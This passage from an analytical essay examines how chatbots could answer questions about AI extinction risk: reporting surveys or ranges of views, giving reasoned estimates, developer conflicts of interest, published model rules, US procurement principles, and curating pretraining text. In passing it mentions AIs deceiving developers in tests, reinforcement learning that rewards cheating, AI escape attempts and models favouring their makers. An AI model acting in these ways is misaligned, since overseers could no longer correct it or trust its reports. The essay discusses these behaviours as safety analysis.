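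Steerability does not solve the main problem, because a user who requests no perspective still needs an answer. Steerability is also hard to check. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares how models make decisions for organisations, argues that a steered model should adopt the requested policy, not just imitate its outputs. In one domain, models reached decisions in very different ways but were about equally accurate, so their answers alone would not have revealed the difference. A model playing a sceptic might similarly repeat sceptics' best-known claims about extinction but fail to apply their reasoning to a question they haven't discussed.

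Of the three, Overton pluralism comes closest to reporting a range of views. It is attractive because the developer doesn't have to decide who is right. One earlier system combined a base model with several models trained for particular communities and used another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single model, even a small one, to present several views by itself.

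Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that this range, the Overton window, may be difficult to define. For example, they would have to decide whether a chatbot should include the views of people who think AI catastrophe is almost certain, or of those who think the question is silly. If the developer lets the model infer the limits from its training text, the people who write most will help set them. Self-selection would then affect which opinions the model presents as respectable, even if it never endorses one.

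Declining to choose can also hide a danger. Suppose engineers' estimates of the chance that a bridge will collapse this year run from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. A driver who is told only that engineers disagree, which is true, might cross, but few drivers would cross after hearing the numbers, because even 5% is far more risk than people accept from a bridge.

A model has no special knowledge of humanity's future, so its own estimate would look more precise than it is. That is a fair reason for the model to decline to give one, but it doesn't justify leaving out other people's estimates. A reply that gives the range of those estimates and the main reasons behind them avoids most of the problem.

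### Reasoning from evidence

A model could instead try to estimate the risk. Ideally, its estimates would be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Of the five policies, this is the only one under which the model's answer would change because the risk had changed. If developers found a reliable way to keep AI under control, a good forecast of the risk would fall at once, whereas old text and old surveys would stay the same.

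Nobody can check a model's calibration on extinction, which happens once or never. Researchers could test the model on related questions that do get answers, such as whether an AI system will cause a certain kind of accident within a year, but they would need many of them. If n independent events each have a 10% chance, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), so telling a true rate of 10% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 events. Passing such a test would still be only indirect evidence that the model is calibrated on extinction, which has no precedent.

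The estimates in Opper's poll vary widely, which isn't encouraging. A model's reasoning also starts from facts and arguments it learned from the same self-selected writers.

But surveyed researchers also disagreed widely, and a user can more easily challenge a model's estimate if the model shows its steps. If it gives a separate probability that future AIs will try to escape control, a user who disagrees can change that number and recalculate the overall risk, which isn't possible if the model gives only "10%".

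For forecasts, a reasoned estimate alongside the range of survey answers is more useful than either alone. The user can see from the range not to take the model's number too seriously, and from the reasons that the number isn't arbitrary.

### When everyone hears the same answer

More than a billion people use AI. A newspaper columnist who puts the risk at 10% competes with other columnists, but a popular chatbot can give roughly the same figure to everyone who asks. If people then repeat it to each other, they may think they each arrived at 10% independently.

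This matters even if each person would have guessed badly alone, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If N people's estimates each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N).

If each person's estimate is typically off by 20 points (σ), the average of 100 estimates is off by about 2 points when their mistakes are independent. If a shared source raises the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) to 0.5, the error is about 14 points, and adding more people barely reduces it. Consulting a second chatbot wouldn't help much either, since Kauk found that models from 33 developers give similar answers. Three chatbots that all give 10% may be closer to one opinion than to three. Later models may also train on their answers.

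Estimates of extinction risk are so uncertain that disagreement about them is useful information, whereas people lose nothing by all learning the same correct boiling point for water. A single confident number removes that information, whether it comes from the web, a survey or the model's own reasoning. Asking models to mention the range of opinion is a simple safeguard, although users who read only the first line will miss it.

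### What developers stand to gain

The companies that decide how a chatbot talks about AI risk also sell the AI. A low estimate of the risk could reassure customers and lawmakers. A high one could help a company that presents itself as the careful alternative, or support strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. It is therefore hard to predict which estimate a company would prefer, and different companies may prefer different ones.

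They have political reasons too. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic stressed its political neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* notes that the answers Anthropic counts as neutral can include lines about respecting traditional values and institutions, and interprets the training as an effort to align Claude with US political demands.

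That interpretation is plausible, but the timing and one example can't establish a motive. Conservatives and liberals both pay for chatbots, so a company might want its chatbot to work for both regardless of who is in government.

Some models seem to favour the companies that made them. Betley and colleagues found such a bias in Claude's answers about the AI bubble, but nobody has shown that a similar bias affects estimates of extinction risk, or that any company intended the bias they found.

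The conflict of interest affects the five policies unequally. A developer has the least freedom to bias the answer if it promises to report a published survey, because outsiders can check the number. Having the model reason its way to an estimate has the best chance of being accurate, but it is also the hardest policy to audit, so it gives the developer the most freedom. If a company wanted its model to say 6% rather than 10% and trained it accordingly, the model could give plausible reasons for 6%, and outsiders could not prove that the number was wrong.

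A developer could ease this problem by publishing the base model's answers next to the finished model's and disclosing any post-training examples about AI risk. Outsiders would then know if the answers had changed, though they would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

### What the written rules say

Two leading developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI rewrote its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a new structure built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

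*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the new rules, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook.

The rule leaves open whether a model should answer the extinction question with a range of views or a reasoned estimate, since either could be objective. It gives less support to adopting the public's opinion or the web's average without examining the evidence. It's also unclear whether a user who adds "what do you think?" is asking the model to take a side or just make a forecast.

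OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that objectivity is a firmer default than tone or style. A user can change a model's tone with a hint, but has to ask explicitly for a different point of view. So a user shouldn't get a higher estimate of AI risk just for sounding worried. OpenAI adds that intelligence alone can't settle tradeoffs between values, which is a reason not to let an intelligent model decide how much risk humanity should accept.

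The passages on AI risk in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) mostly govern what the model does. The document commits the company to the principle that humanity "should be in control of how AI is used". Its strictest rules require the model to avoid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks. It also lists misaligned goals as one of three broad kinds of risk, alongside mistakes in carrying out tasks and harmful instructions.

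*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. The new list of risks combines misaligned goals and mistakes under "failures originating with GPT", a change Mowshowitz would reverse. Mowshowitz welcomes a new section that requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. A chatbot could meet these requirements whether it put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%.

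OpenAI is open about having its own interests. One of the three goals in the 2025 version is to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". In March 2026, the company explained that such goals should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the rules, but are not direct instructions to the model. The rules are ambiguous about how to answer a question about extinction, so concern for the company's reputation could influence the answer without breaking them.

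Other commitments favour the opposite approach. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. It also promises never to use system messages (system prompts) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise is one of its "red-line principles", and Mowshowitz reports that these did not change in October. But the promise covers only system messages, and a company can also change what a model says about AI through the text it trains the model on and the answers it rewards.

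In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that this Anthropic document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Emphasizing character leaves more to the model's judgement than rules do. Two readers of the constitution could agree that Claude should be honest about AI risk but disagree about whether honesty requires giving a numerical estimate.

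Anthropic's guidance on controversial subjects doesn't settle this either, since its examples don't include AI risk. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz raises another unsettled question, which is how Claude should take the company's own interests into account "in an integrated and virtuous way". This question arises directly when a user asks whether companies like Anthropic are endangering humanity.

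A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles for the models the US government buys. That December, the White House budget director issued a memo explaining how agencies must apply them (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The ideological neutrality principle bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

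Agencies must put both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in an acquisition letter that May. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and known risks, and must give users a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask how the developer's instructions handle questions on which information is contradictory or open to interpretation. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

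The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. It does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there, and it does not cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public. Companies may still prefer to train one model for both the government and the public.

The memo does not mention AI risk. On a natural reading, the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty favours giving the range of estimates over a bare "10%". Neither principle requires a model to match public opinion.

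The word "intentionally" matters because a developer hasn't intentionally encoded anything if its model leans towards alarm or reassurance only because of who wrote the training text. If the developer then trains the model to answer differently, it has acted intentionally, and a critic could call the new answer ideological. So the rule might make some companies more willing to leave an accidental bias alone than to correct it. A company could reply that a forecast is a factual matter, covered by the truth-seeking principle, but that argument would be harder to make for a model's views on whether to slow AI down.

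### Curating text about AI before post-training

Some people want developers to intervene earlier, by changing the writing about AI in models' pretraining data. They would remove much of the writing about hostile AI, including safety research and science fiction, and add many stories in which AIs help and protect people. They want to make models behave better. Any change in how much risk models say AI poses would be a side effect, though possibly a large one.

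Supporters of changing the training text start from the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, and they doubt that post-training fully undoes the effect of pretraining text. They also argue that changing the mix of text is easier than inventing a new way to train models, and that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be very valuable. Most want companies to train on less writing about the dangers of AI, but don't want people to stop writing about them.

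The main worry is that some of the warnings are true. A model that has never read about AIs deceiving their developers can't tell a user that it has happened in tests, and would be less useful to a researcher trying to prevent it. If asked how likely extinction is, it might give a low number because it has never seen the arguments for a high one, and users could be reassured by an answer that came from ignorance.

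A filter can't easily keep the true warnings. The keyword filter that Tice and colleagues used removed warnings, rebuttals and neutral news reports together. A more careful filter would need somebody to decide which warnings should stay. The developer has a stake in that decision, because removing text about the dangers of AI for safety reasons would also remove criticism of AI companies, including itself.

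The truth of a warning about AI can depend on whether models read it. If models misbehave mainly because they have absorbed stories about misbehaving AIs, removing those stories from the training data makes the warnings less true. If they misbehave because reinforcement learning rewards cheating, though, removing the warnings leaves the danger in place and makes it harder to recognise. The experiments give some support to the first explanation for small models, but they don't rule out the second, and both could be right.

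Developers could keep most of the benefit of correcting the web's view without deleting anything. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AIs to ordinary text improved the models' choices much more than filtering did. The warnings about AI stayed in the corpus, so a model could still learn them.

Adding documents has its own drawback, however. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accounts of AIs that could have escaped control, and in 300 of them the AI tried to. A developer adds 2,000 invented accounts in which the AI does not try to escape. The share of accounts with an escape attempt falls from 30% to 10%. In the two-step calculation used earlier, a model that treated all the accounts as evidence would lower its estimate of the probability of catastrophe from about 10% to about 5%, although the developer had learned nothing new about real AIs.

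The lower estimate might be partly justified if the invented stories make that model safer. But the stories don't affect models that other companies build without them, and the user asked about AI in general. A forecast should change in response to measurements of how models behave, not fiction written to improve their behaviour.

Labelling the invented documents as fiction, while keeping reports of real incidents in the corpus, might help the model learn how it should act from the stories and what AIs have done from the reports. A developer could also let the model search for recent evidence before it answers a question about risk. It is uncertain whether models would keep the lessons from stories and reports separate. The study of models trained on documents about exploitative users found that the models' general view of the world also became darker. Documents about kind AIs could make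 it brighter.

Secrecy would make these problems worse. If a company publishes its filter and samples of the documents it adds, outsiders can look for warnings the filter removed and retrain a small model without the changes to see how its answers differ. The federal memo already allows agencies to ask vendors about pretraining decisions that affect the factual accuracy of a model's answers. Using a filter that removes most writing about the dangers of AI would seem to be such a decision.
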